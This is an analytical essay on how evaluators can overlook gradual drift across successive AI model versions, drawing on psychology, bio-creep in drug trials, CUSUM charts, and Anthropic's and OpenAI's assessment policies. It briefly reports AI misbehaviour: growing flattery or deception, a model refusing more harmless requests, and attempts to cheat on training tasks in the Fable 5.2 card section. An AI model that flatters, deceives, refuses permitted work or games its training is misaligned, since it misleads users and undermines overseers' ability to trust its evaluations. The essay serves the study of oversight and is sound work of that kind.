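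With thirty answers, however, those two figures for the reference mean about six and eight rejections, and chance could easily produce that difference. Arena's correction used thousands of votes. One evaluator's standard also may not follow her colleagues' average, so a correction estimated from the whole team might not suit her.

Chen and colleagues suggest an even stricter reference, a set of saved answers to saved questions, because an unchanged model still receives new questions. They also recommend asking judges separately which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. But they advise against reporting only the corrected figure. If people now need more from an AI model, a company should know that its unchanged product no longer satisfies them.

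### Faults that become rarer or more common

Arena voters were judging products that kept improving. A model's character can also get worse, and the fear is that evaluators will come to accept what they once rejected. Evidence about that comes from experiments on categories, not from Arena.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students a thousand dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue. The students said whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the experimenters made blue dots rarer for some of the students. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other students, who saw an unchanged mix, kept their original standard.

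The same shift occurred with more complicated material. People who reviewed 240 proposals for scientific studies rejected more of the ethically borderline ones once clearly unethical proposals had become rare. In further experiments with dots, warning people that the mix would change did not prevent the shift, and neither did telling them to be consistent or paying them for consistency.

When the experimenters made blue dots more common instead, people called fewer of them blue. This result bears most directly on a model whose character is getting worse. If Nadia judged replies the same way, she would let more borderline flattery pass as the number of flattering replies rose from 4 to 40 in every 100.

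The shift also occurred when the mix changed abruptly. Showing evaluators fewer versions, further apart, may help them notice changes in the model, but a company cannot count on it to keep their standards from moving.

*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes later work by Levari in which the effect shrank or vanished when the rare category also came to include more extreme cases. People seem to judge a borderline case by where it stands among the others they have seen. By this logic, adding a few extreme examples to the cases an evaluator reviews might keep her standard for a fault steady as the fault becomes rarer. If the fault is becoming more common, the same examples would make ordinary cases look even milder.

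Perception may change along with the label. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports that people also judged the similarity of colours differently when 90% of the colours came from one category, even though nobody asked them to name the colours. So a judge's standard and her perception may be harder to separate than the definitions suggest.

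### Feedback can reverse the effect

Researchers who study airport security and cancer screening usually find the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found. When weapons or tumours are rare, people become reluctant to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to 30 or 40%. Rarity mostly changed people's standard for reporting a target, rather than their ability to tell targets from non-targets.

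Feedback seems to explain much of the contradiction. A person who is repeatedly told that her "nothing there" answers are correct learns that targets are rare, so she demands more evidence before reporting one. Without feedback, she may suspect that she is being too strict. But even without feedback, searches for a hidden target have not reliably produced the widening that Levari and colleagues found when people classified single items.

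Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested people closer to professional evaluators. Medical professionals and novices judged whether white blood cells were blast cells, an abnormal kind that can be a sign of leukaemia. Partway through, the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback after each answer, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, though the professionals less so. Without feedback, both groups shifted little or not at all.

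It is hard to say which of these situations applies to an AI evaluator. Nobody tells Nadia whether a reply was truly flattering, so she has no feedback in the experimental sense. But she may know from automatic tests how often the fault occurs, and Lyu and colleagues note that knowing a target is rare can make judges reluctant to report it even without feedback. Her task also varies. Deciding whether a compliment counts as flattery is classification, like judging the dots. Looking for one act of sabotage in a thousand long transcripts is a search for a rare target, where the greater danger is missing it.

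### Conditions that stop being worth a remark

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues studied habituation outside the laboratory in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019). They took 2.18 billion Twitter posts made in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county and week. They compared these counts with local temperatures over the previous fifteen years, measured against the average for 1981 to 1990.

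Unusual cold in a cold season, or heat in a hot and humid one, made people post more about the weather. But the effect faded as the same conditions returned year after year, and after about five years, unusual cold no longer produced extra posts. People seemed to compare the weather with what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving most weight to years two to four.

To find out whether people had adapted, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made those posts more negative after five to ten years, even though people had stopped remarking on the temperatures.

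An evaluator's notes could change in the same way. If Nadia stops writing "too eager to agree", the model may have improved, or she may now consider the fault too ordinary to mention. In the second case, the model's eagerness to agree can still lead users to act on bad advice.

The timescale is harder to apply to evaluators. The last week of March comes once a year, so people can experience unusual weather in that week only five times in five years, while an evaluator can meet five versions of a model in five weeks. We can't tell from Moore and colleagues' data whether the number of experiences or the passage of time matters more. The data also describe whole counties, not individuals tracked by the researchers.

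There is less evidence that people become tolerant of misconduct when it worsens gradually. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman reported such an effect in 2009. But in 2025 Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind Gino's joint papers, that a direct replication had not confirmed the results and that he no longer stood by the paper. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four experiments on people's own conduct, in which severe corruption was more likely when the opportunity came abruptly than when people had first engaged in minor forms. The studies of weather and coloured dots did not involve wrongdoing, so we don't know whether an evaluator would get used to deception by a model as readily as to flattery.

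### Gradual change on a chart

A written record protects against forgetting, but people can still underrate a gradual trend even when they can see the whole record. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025), 799 people saw a chart of winters in a fictional town from 1939 to 2019. Some charts showed the average temperature each winter, and others showed only whether the lake had frozen. The researchers matched the charts so that the trend over time was equally strong in both.

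People who saw the lake chart rated the impact of climate change 7.5 out of 10 on average, while those who saw temperatures rated it 6.6. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap with records from real lakes. They found it again when they drew a trend line through the temperatures, so the people who saw temperatures had not simply overlooked the slope.

Each person in these experiments saw a finished chart once, so the experiments did not involve repeated exposure. They concern how to present a series of versions to someone who must act on it. A slow decline may seem more serious in a chart showing whether each version passed a test than in a chart of average scores.

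That emphasis can mislead. In another experiment, 73% of people who saw a lake chart thought it contained a sudden shift, compared with 56% for temperatures, although the underlying rate of change was constant in both. A manager who sees a run of passes followed by a run of failures may likewise conclude that something went wrong at version 6 and send the developers to look for a cause that does not exist.

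## Choosing the earlier version to compare with

How much an evaluator thinks a model has changed depends on what she compares it with, since it may have changed little since last week but a great deal since last year. She can compare it with the previous version, an older version kept as a fixed reference, or a standard from outside the series, such as the work an employer expects from its staff.

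### Previous version, frozen reference, outside standard

Comparing a model with the previous version is the best way to find out what the latest change did, because little else differs between the two. If the developer changed only the medical training data and the medical answers got worse, the cause is easy to find. But the comparison doesn't show what the model gained or lost before the previous version.

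Comparing a model with a fixed earlier version shows the total change, but not when it happened or what caused it, since dozens of alterations may separate the two versions. It also doesn't show whether either version is good enough. A model that makes half as many coding errors as last year's may still make too many to work unsupervised.

Evaluators can answer that last question with an outside standard. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, proposed in *How close is AI to taking my job* choosing tasks that people regularly do at work and checking from time to time how well AI does them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, did this with Epoch's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the models as they would grade an employee, so that 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. The leading models, Claude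 Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because Epoch would have rejected the same work from a person or sent it back.

A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. The result was the same as in October, even though Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. A pass-or-fail result doesn't show this kind of progress until a model reaches the pass mark, or any further progress after that. The result also depends on whose work sets the pass mark. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor, but not as well as it would expect of an employee.

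An outside standard can also drift if graders come to expect more, as voters on Chatbot Arena did. Saved examples of human work should help keep the standard steady. For example, Epoch has a simple chart that its designer made for a task on which Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart.

### Ten small steps and one large one

Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players, also work for AI models when judges choose between two answers. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected win rate is

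1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Suppose a developer makes ten updates in a row, and each adds 25 points.

| Comparison | Rating gap | Expected win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version with the next | 25 | 53.6% | about 1,500 |
| First version with the last | 250 | 80.8% | about 18 |

The last column shows how many comparisons are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a test with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. One step raises the win rate 3.6 points above an even split, while all ten together raise it 30.8 points. Doubling the win rate's distance from an even split cuts the number of comparisons needed to roughly a quarter.

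An evaluator who makes 200 comparisons at each step has about a 17% chance of detecting any given step. Over the whole series she will detect one or two steps on average, with about a 15% chance of detecting none. The steps she detects will also look too large, because a version needs about 114 wins out of 200 to pass the test. That is a measured gain of 49 points, nearly twice the true one. She may well conclude that the model improved sharply twice and otherwise not at all, when it actually improved at a constant rate.

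This would happen even to an evaluator with perfect attention and no habituation. She could recover the trend by adding up all ten measured differences, including those too small to pass the test, but their chance errors would accumulate too. After 2,000 comparisons, her estimate of the total change would have a standard error of about 78 points. Comparing the first version directly with the last would give a standard error of about 31 points after only 200 comparisons.

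Eighteen comparisons are enough to detect the total change, but not to measure it precisely. If the last version wins 15 of them, its true win rate could plausibly be from 61% to 94%. Adding up the gains between successive versions, unlike comparing the first and last directly, also assumes that judges value the same qualities throughout. If version 2 beat version 1 because it was briefer, and version 3 beat version 2 because it was warmer, the sum of the two gains may not predict how version 3 would do against version 1.

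### A threshold that any total change can pass

Under the definition of a behavioural shift from Ciaperoni and colleagues, only a step between neighbouring versions that exceeds the threshold ε counts. If none of the T steps in a series does, then all we know about the total change in the measure B is that

|B(M_T) − B(M₀)| ≤ T × ε.

A rule that limits only the change from one version to the next allows more total change with every release, so any total change can pass if it is spread over enough versions. Releasing versions more often therefore weakens the rule. A tendency that grows by 24 points a year moves 12 points per version with two versions a year, but only 2 points with one a month. Only the first series would exceed a 10-point threshold, although users end up with the same model in both cases.

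Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point. If each score comes from 200 prompts, two versions that both have a true rate of 90% will often differ by 3 points by chance. A threshold much below 6 points will therefore produce frequent false alarms. A better approach is to keep the rule for neighbouring versions and add a second limit on the total distance from a frozen reference.

### How small losses accumulate in medicine

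Drug regulators have worried about this problem for decades. When an effective treatment already exists, researchers often can't ethically give patients a placebo, so they test whether a new drug is "not much worse" than the existing one. In these non-inferiority trials, researchers accept a loss of effectiveness up to a fixed margin, perhaps because the new drug is safer or easier to take. If the new drug becomes the comparator in the next trial, these losses can accumulate. Gladstone and Vach (2014) call this bio-creep in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*.

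*Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns of bio-creep when researchers test new stents and valves only against the previous generation. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, recommends basing the non-inferiority margin at least partly on the older drug's original placebo trials, which provide a reference outside the chain of successive comparisons.

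In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked whether the same thing could happen to medical software that its maker keeps updating. They simulated several automatic approval rules for software that classifies patients, allowing a loss of up to 5 percentage points on either of two measures of accuracy. In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse than the approved version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next, so every update looked like an acceptable trade while both measures declined. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better.

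The table shows the share of positive cases that the final approved version correctly identified.

| Approval rule | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing updates only with the last approved version let the software lose about 7 points in the steady decline. Comparing them only with the first version prevented most of that loss but did badly once the software had improved, because an update could lose much of that gain and still beat the first version. A frozen reference that has become too easy to beat has the same weakness.

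The rule that compared each proposal with every approved version, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first failure, did well in both simulations. It also limited the expected number of wrong approvals over a run of 15 rounds. However, the software improved more slowly under this rule. When the proposals improved quickly, its average accuracy over the run was 75.3%, compared with 77.0% when each proposal was checked only against the last approved version.

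These safeguards assume that the patients stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses the harder case where the data change over time. Poorly run comparisons add to the risk because they make two treatments look more alike than they are. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior one can rise from 2.5% to between 8 and 10%. Similarly, a grader who sometimes picks an answer at random would make the difference between two model versions look smaller than it is.

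It is less clear how often bio-creep happens. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated sequences of eleven drug trials and found it rare as long as each drug's effect stayed constant from trial to trial. In the case they describe most fully, an ineffective drug was approved in 0.6% of sequences. When the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily, this happened in 16.3% of sequences in the worst setting.

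In those simulations, the quality of new drugs did not depend on the current standard. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also simulated new drugs that resembled the current standard, which is closer to how AI models develop, since each version usually starts from its predecessor. In one such setting, where new drugs were slightly weaker on average, 23% of sequences led to the approval of an ineffective drug.

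A misleading first result also contributed to later errors. In sequences that later led to the approval of an ineffective drug, the first drug's estimated benefit had been about a fifth larger than in the others. An evaluator should therefore measure a frozen reference with a large sample, because an error in its score will affect every later comparison.

Evidence from real trials is mixed. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, obtained results for 63 registered trials and found, to their surprise, that the new treatments were better on average. But the margins may do little to keep out worse treatments. Gladstone and Vach examined the margins of 174 trials. If 69% of the treatments entering such trials were truly worse than the standard, as they assumed, a treatment that passed the median trial would still have had a 56% chance of being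 worse. So if treatments did not decline, it was probably because most new ones were good, not because the trials would have stopped bad ones.

None of this research measured people who evaluate AI models, but the parallel suggests that they should be most careful when judging changes in character. Developers work hard to raise capability, so new versions are usually more capable. Evaluators can't assume that character has improved too, because a tendency such as flattery can grow as a side effect of training for something else.

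### Adding up small deviations

Factories face a similar problem when a machine slowly goes out of adjustment. The statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954, the cumulative-sum chart. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes its main use as detecting gradual shifts. The chart keeps a running total of how far each measurement lies above a fixed target:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − T − k)

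Here x_t is the score of version t, T is the target, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total S starts at zero and cannot go negative. If S exceeds a chosen level h, the chart gives an alarm. *Formulas for Cumulative Sums* gives a matching formula for downward shifts.

Suppose an evaluator counts flattering replies in 100 test conversations with each version. The acceptable count is 10, and chance typically moves it by about 3. She sets k at 1.5 and h at 12.

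| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering replies | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 9 | 12.5 | 16 |

Each version gives at most one more flattering reply than the version before it. Even a count of 15 would not be unusual for a model whose true rate was still 10. But the total passes 12 at version 9, and chance would rarely push so many counts in the same direction. The total was last at zero at version 2, which suggests roughly when the rise began.

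The chart works because the target stays fixed. If the evaluator reset it to the latest score each time, she would again be comparing each checkpoint only with the one before it. A lower alarm level would catch a rise sooner but also produce more false alarms. The chart suits tendencies that should stay constant, such as flattery. For coding skill, which the developer is trying to raise, an alarm would only show that the skill was rising as planned.

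### When small steps lose nothing

Adjacent comparison does not always lose information. If a developer scores every version once on the same unchanged test, the steps add up exactly to the total:

[B(M₁) − B(M₀)] + [B(M₂) − B(M₁)] + … + [B(M_T) − B(M_{T−1})] = B(M_T) − B(M₀)

Each score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, along with any chance error in it. The evaluator in the Elo example lost precision because she collected new judgements of both versions at every step.

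The sum fails when someone replaces the test, the graders become stricter, or an evaluator relies on memory. It also fails if she keeps only her verdicts, because ten verdicts of "no difference" add up to no change, regardless of the scores.

Suppose version 6 scores 63% on one test and version 7 scores 50% on a harder one. Nobody can tell from these scores whether the model improved. If version 6 scores 46% on the harder test, then version 7 gained 4 points. The developer still can't simply add that gain to earlier ones measured on the old test, because points on different tests don't measure the same thing. Running version 1 on the harder test as well gives the total change since version 1 on a single scale. Ciaperoni and colleagues likewise ask for a shared measurement, such as the same prompts for both versions, before anyone tries to explain a change.

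Medical researchers have a similar solution when they look for the shortest course of treatment that still works. If they shorten it a little in each new trial, they risk bio-creep, in which small losses of effectiveness add up from one trial to the next. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids this by testing all the durations in one trial. A developer who has kept every checkpoint can do the same at much lower cost by running them all on today's test with today's graders.

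A test can become less meaningful even if it doesn't change. Hong and colleagues compare models trained for a particular benchmark to a student coached for a college entrance exam. In that case, the steps between checkpoints still add up to the total gain in test performance, but that gain may not carry over to other work.

### What an old reference costs

Old tests stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts models in unfamiliar environments, and 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI describes these results as the most the tests can measure, so any later model can at best tie them. Models can reach that point quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling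 with the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Replacing mastered tasks leaves more room to measure what models still get wrong. But if an evaluator keeps doing this, the average score on the current tasks may barely rise, however much the models improve. She can avoid this problem by continuing to count the mastered tasks as passed.

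A frozen reference model can become too easy to beat in the same way. If a new version is 800 Elo points ahead of the reference, it wins 99.0% of comparisons. A further gain of 25 points raises that to 99.1%. An evaluator would need to compare each of the two newer versions with the reference about 83,000 times to detect that gain, but would need only about 1,500 comparisons if she compared them directly with each other.

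Comparing a model with an earlier version that cannot do a task at all does not show how fast the ability is improving. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes, so the comparison shows gains in both success and speed. A model from before AI could operate a computer would score zero, and comparing Astra with it would show only that the ability now exists.

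Outside evaluators also lose access to an old model when its developer withdraws it from service, even if the developer keeps the weights. Judges can still compare the old model's saved answers with a new model's answers to the same questions, but they cannot find out how the old model would have handled a question that nobody asked it.

### References that overlap

The practical solution is to use more than one reference. Suppose Nadia, the invented evaluator, can make only 200 comparisons for each new version. If she uses half of them on the previous version and half on a frozen reference, her chance of detecting a single 25-point step falls from about 17% to 11%. But she has about an 80% chance of detecting the total change after four steps, and is nearly certain to detect it by the tenth.

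When new versions win about nine comparisons in ten against the frozen reference, she should freeze a more recent version as well. For a given number of comparisons, the error in the measured gap, relative to the gap's size, is smallest around that win rate and grows beyond it.

She should keep the old reference for the next few versions. Each time, she can give both references and the new model the same questions, mix the answers and hide from the graders which model wrote each one. This measures the difference between the two references directly, so she can still compare later results with the start of the series. She can also use the unchanged models to check whether the graders' standards have moved, as unchanged models were used in the correction of the Arena votes. For a tendency that should stay constant, she can run a cumulative-sum chart alongside these comparisons.

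An outside standard takes more work because people have to grade whole tasks, so she would apply it less often. Feng and colleagues suggest a similar approach for medical software, with an automatic rule for routine updates and a full expert review every couple of years. Two years is too long for a model that gets a new version every week. Nadia's manager could instead order a full review whenever the distance from the frozen reference passes a set limit, and at least every few months in any case.

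## Which versions AI developers compare before release

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic had a rule much like the one suggested for Nadia's manager. Under it, a model needed a full assessment when it differed by a set amount from the last one fully assessed, or after about six months of smaller improvements. Anthropic now publishes a risk report covering all its released models every three to six months, and uses its own judgement to decide whether a new model needs a separate analysis sooner. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra against a written threshold that does not depend on any earlier model.

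| Developer | What prompts a full assessment | What it measures the new version against | Does it test unfinished checkpoints? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The calendar, or a model it judges significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed | Models already analysed, and written thresholds | Yes, for example several snapshots of Opus 4.6 |
| OpenAI | A planned launch | Written thresholds, its own earlier models and rivals' models | Not established, though outside researchers have compared an early and a late checkpoint of o3 |
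| Google DeepMind | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Google took part in an outside assessment by METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using in-house between February 16 and March 16. Because the assessment covered whatever was in use during a fixed month, it didn't rely on anyone noticing that a model had changed. But it doesn't show which earlier model Google compares a new Gemini with.

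### Anthropic's compute rule

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The company promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines the amount of calculation used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. For example, a developer that uses three times the calculation, with methods three times as efficient, raises effective compute ninefold. Anthropic also promised to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

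The fourfold rule applied even during a training run, because Anthropic wanted to avoid training past a dangerous level before anyone had checked. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning while the model was still about a factor of six below that level, so that a model could grow fourfold between tests and still have some room left. Because a mid-run checkpoint may look weaker than the finished model will be, Anthropic promised to fine-tune such checkpoints before testing them.

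Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, required the company to first check whether a model was "notably more capable than the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment". That meant at least four times the effective compute, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the same wording. If a model met neither condition, the policy required no further testing, though the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could still order a full assessment.

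Anthropic had practical reasons for moving from three months to six. According to Anthropic (2026), one round of tests under the old rule finished three days late, and the delay gave staff time to get better performance out of the model. The company also found that the three-month schedule led teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness. In one area, its tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and it said its methods could not yet confidently predict such margins.

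### Where the count starts

Suppose Anthropic has fully assessed a model, and each later release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The table shows how much effective compute has grown by each release, measured from three possible starting points. Bold figures exceed the fourfold trigger.

| Release | Since the last release | Since the last assessed model | Since the original model |
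|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| 2 | 1.5× | 2.3× | 2.3× |
| 3 | 1.5× | 3.4× | 3.4× |
| 4 | 1.5× | **5.1×** | **5.1×** |
| 5 | 1.5× | 1.5× | **7.6×** |
| 6 | 1.5× | 2.3× | **11.4×** |
| 7 | 1.5× | 3.4× | **17.1×** |
| 8 | 1.5× | **5.1×** | **25.6×** |

A count from the last release never reaches four, however many releases there are. By the eighth, the model has more than 25 times the effective compute of the last one that anybody had to assess. Anthropic's count, from the last assessed model, reaches the trigger at the fourth release, starts again, and reaches it again at the eighth. In general, if each release multiplies effective compute by g, an assessment falls due at the first release n for which

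gⁿ ≥ 4.

With steps of 1.2 instead of 1.5, that would be the eighth release. If the releases were monthly, the six-month condition would be met first. But if the clock restarted with each release, it would never reach six months either.

Comparing each release with the same earlier model triggers an assessment at the fourth release and every one after it. Anthropic made a similar commitment when it launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025, promising a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic can't avoid these reports by improving its models in small steps, but they become a lot of work once every new frontier model qualifies.

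The size of the step between releases also matters. If each release is 1.5 times the previous one, a model just under four times the last assessed one can go unassessed, and the next release will be just under six times, which is still within the margin of the 2023 policy. If each release is 3.9 times the previous one, the first would not be assessed and the second would be about 15 times the last assessed model. A check made only at release would then come far too late, which is why the original rule also covered models still in training.

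The policy set only a minimum, and Anthropic has tested small releases as well. Opus 4.1 was similar enough to Opus 4 that Anthropic published an addendum instead of a full system card, but the *System Card Addendum* (2025) still includes a section of evaluations under the policy.

### From a number to a judgement

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced the old policy with one built around regular risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the new policy also dropped Anthropic's original promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic now says it cannot commit to following its full safety recommendations without regard to what its competitors do.

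Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, requires the company to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The policy doesn't define "significantly" with a number, and it has no fourfold trigger. A similar rule for models used only inside the company gives Anthropic 30 days to publish after it decides that one of them poses significantly greater risks. Both rules apply to models in use, whereas the 2023 rule also applied during training.

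The starting point has also become less certain. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, and a system card counts as public analysis. If every card covers the relevant risks, the reference point moves forward with every release, and the rule comes close to measuring change from the previous release. This is less dangerous than in the compute example, because each card contains some kind of assessment. But a card could discuss only what has changed and rely on an earlier card for the rest, and that card may have relied on one before it.

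The regular risk reports protect against this because they must cover every publicly available model and estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, whether or not anything has changed. But they can be months apart. The report that covered models as of July 15, 2026 did not include Opus 5, which was released nine days later, so Opus 5's system card had to stand in until the next report.

Two parts of Anthropic's current policy, which cover biological and chemical weapons, compare new models with a much older reference. Anthropic asks whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. Its example of the situation without the new model is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. A new model therefore can't seem harmless merely because last month's model offered nearly the same help.

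The other is the threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to cross it is for progress to run at double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research, measured over at least three generations of models. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. Because the baseline predates AI's contribution, a slow acceleration can't raise the rate against which Anthropic judges later progress. In July the company added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were only keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

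Anthropic also changes the policy in small steps. It has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them since February 2026, and it logs how each differs from the one before. It described the changes in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications. Someone who read only these logs could fail to notice how much the rules have changed, but Anthropic keeps the old versions online, so anyone can compare the first with the latest.

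### Which older models appear

In the summaries and announcements for its 2026 models, Anthropic mostly makes comparisons with recent ones.

| New model | Date | Earlier models in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 30 | Sonnet 4.6, and stronger models of the Opus and Mythos classes |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | Opus 4.8, eight weeks older, and Fable 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Opus 5, the last under six weeks older |
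| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | Fable 5.1, ten weeks older, and Opus 5.5 |

These comparisons suit customers deciding whether to upgrade. For instance, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models produce text up to 30% faster than the 5.1 versions. But such comparisons do not show how Fable 5.2 differs from what Anthropic was selling a year earlier. To find out, a reader would have to link results from several cards, which works only where the tests stayed the same.

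Sonnet 5 shows why it helps to compare a new model with more than one existing model. Anthropic found it better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. It also refused malicious coding requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, though it refused more harmless ones too. But it was less well aligned than recent Opus and Mythos models. Someone who saw only the comparison with Sonnet 4.6 would have concluded that the model's character had mostly improved, without knowing that Anthropic already had better-behaved models.

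Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who has reviewed many of these cards, says in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that he now concentrates on what is new in each. He says that scores usually rise moderately and Anthropic then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of those decisions are good, but he wants the company to explain what score would have led to a different decision.

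Mowshowitz's example is an exercise in which teams of experts worked on a biological problem with a model's help. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5. No team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz calls the results a modest improvement, adds that "the frog continues to boil", and doubts that this method will catch the decisive step in advance. If nobody sets a limit beforehand, a rise from 8.4 to 15 days can seem acceptable just because earlier rises were.

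Results from training snapshots are harder to compare over time than results from releases. The Fable 5.2 card, for example, covers attempts to cheat on training tasks and the model's behaviour in pilot use. Plotting the same measurement at every snapshot would make such findings easier to compare.

### Conclusions that carry over from earlier models

A developer can save work by arguing that an old safety assessment also applies to a new model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a case in which Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and argued that this conclusion would hold for future models within a stated scope. That scope works like the frozen starting point in the compute example, as long as Anthropic compares each new model with the scope's limits and not with the last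 model that fell within them.

Later system cards use similar reasoning. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 did not advance capabilities beyond those of its most capable model. It pointed out that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk.

This argument is sensible for capability. If Fable 5 couldn't carry out a certain attack, a weaker model probably can't either. The argument is less convincing for character, because a model can be less capable than its predecessor but more willing to deceive. Anthropic did examine Opus 5's character, but "no new concerning properties" is a comparison with earlier models. A fault that Fable 5 already had would not be new, and if several models in a row each had slightly more of it, the same statement could be true in each model's card.

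Risk can also rise without changing a broad risk label. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Sonnet 5 as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models, a rise readers couldn't have seen from the label alone. In September, Anthropic raised its rating from very low to low with Fable 5.1, and kept it there for Fable 5.2. So the company can recognise an increase after a run of reassuring comparisons. But readers can't tell from the new label whether it did so promptly, or how much of the increase had built up in earlier models.

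A risk report can change while outsiders are reviewing it. METR (2026) reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 that Anthropic issued on February 11, then reviewed a revised version it received on March 3. It published both reviews with a list of the differences between them, so readers can see what changed and still check either review as a whole.

### OpenAI's written threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, the highest of which is Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

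The threshold is defined by what a model can do, not by how much it improves on the last one. A long series of small improvements would therefore cross it at the same level of ability as one large jump, as long as the people applying it keep interpreting words such as "many" and "well-protected" the same way. OpenAI announced its assessment before the launch, along with plans to restrict the most advanced cyber abilities.

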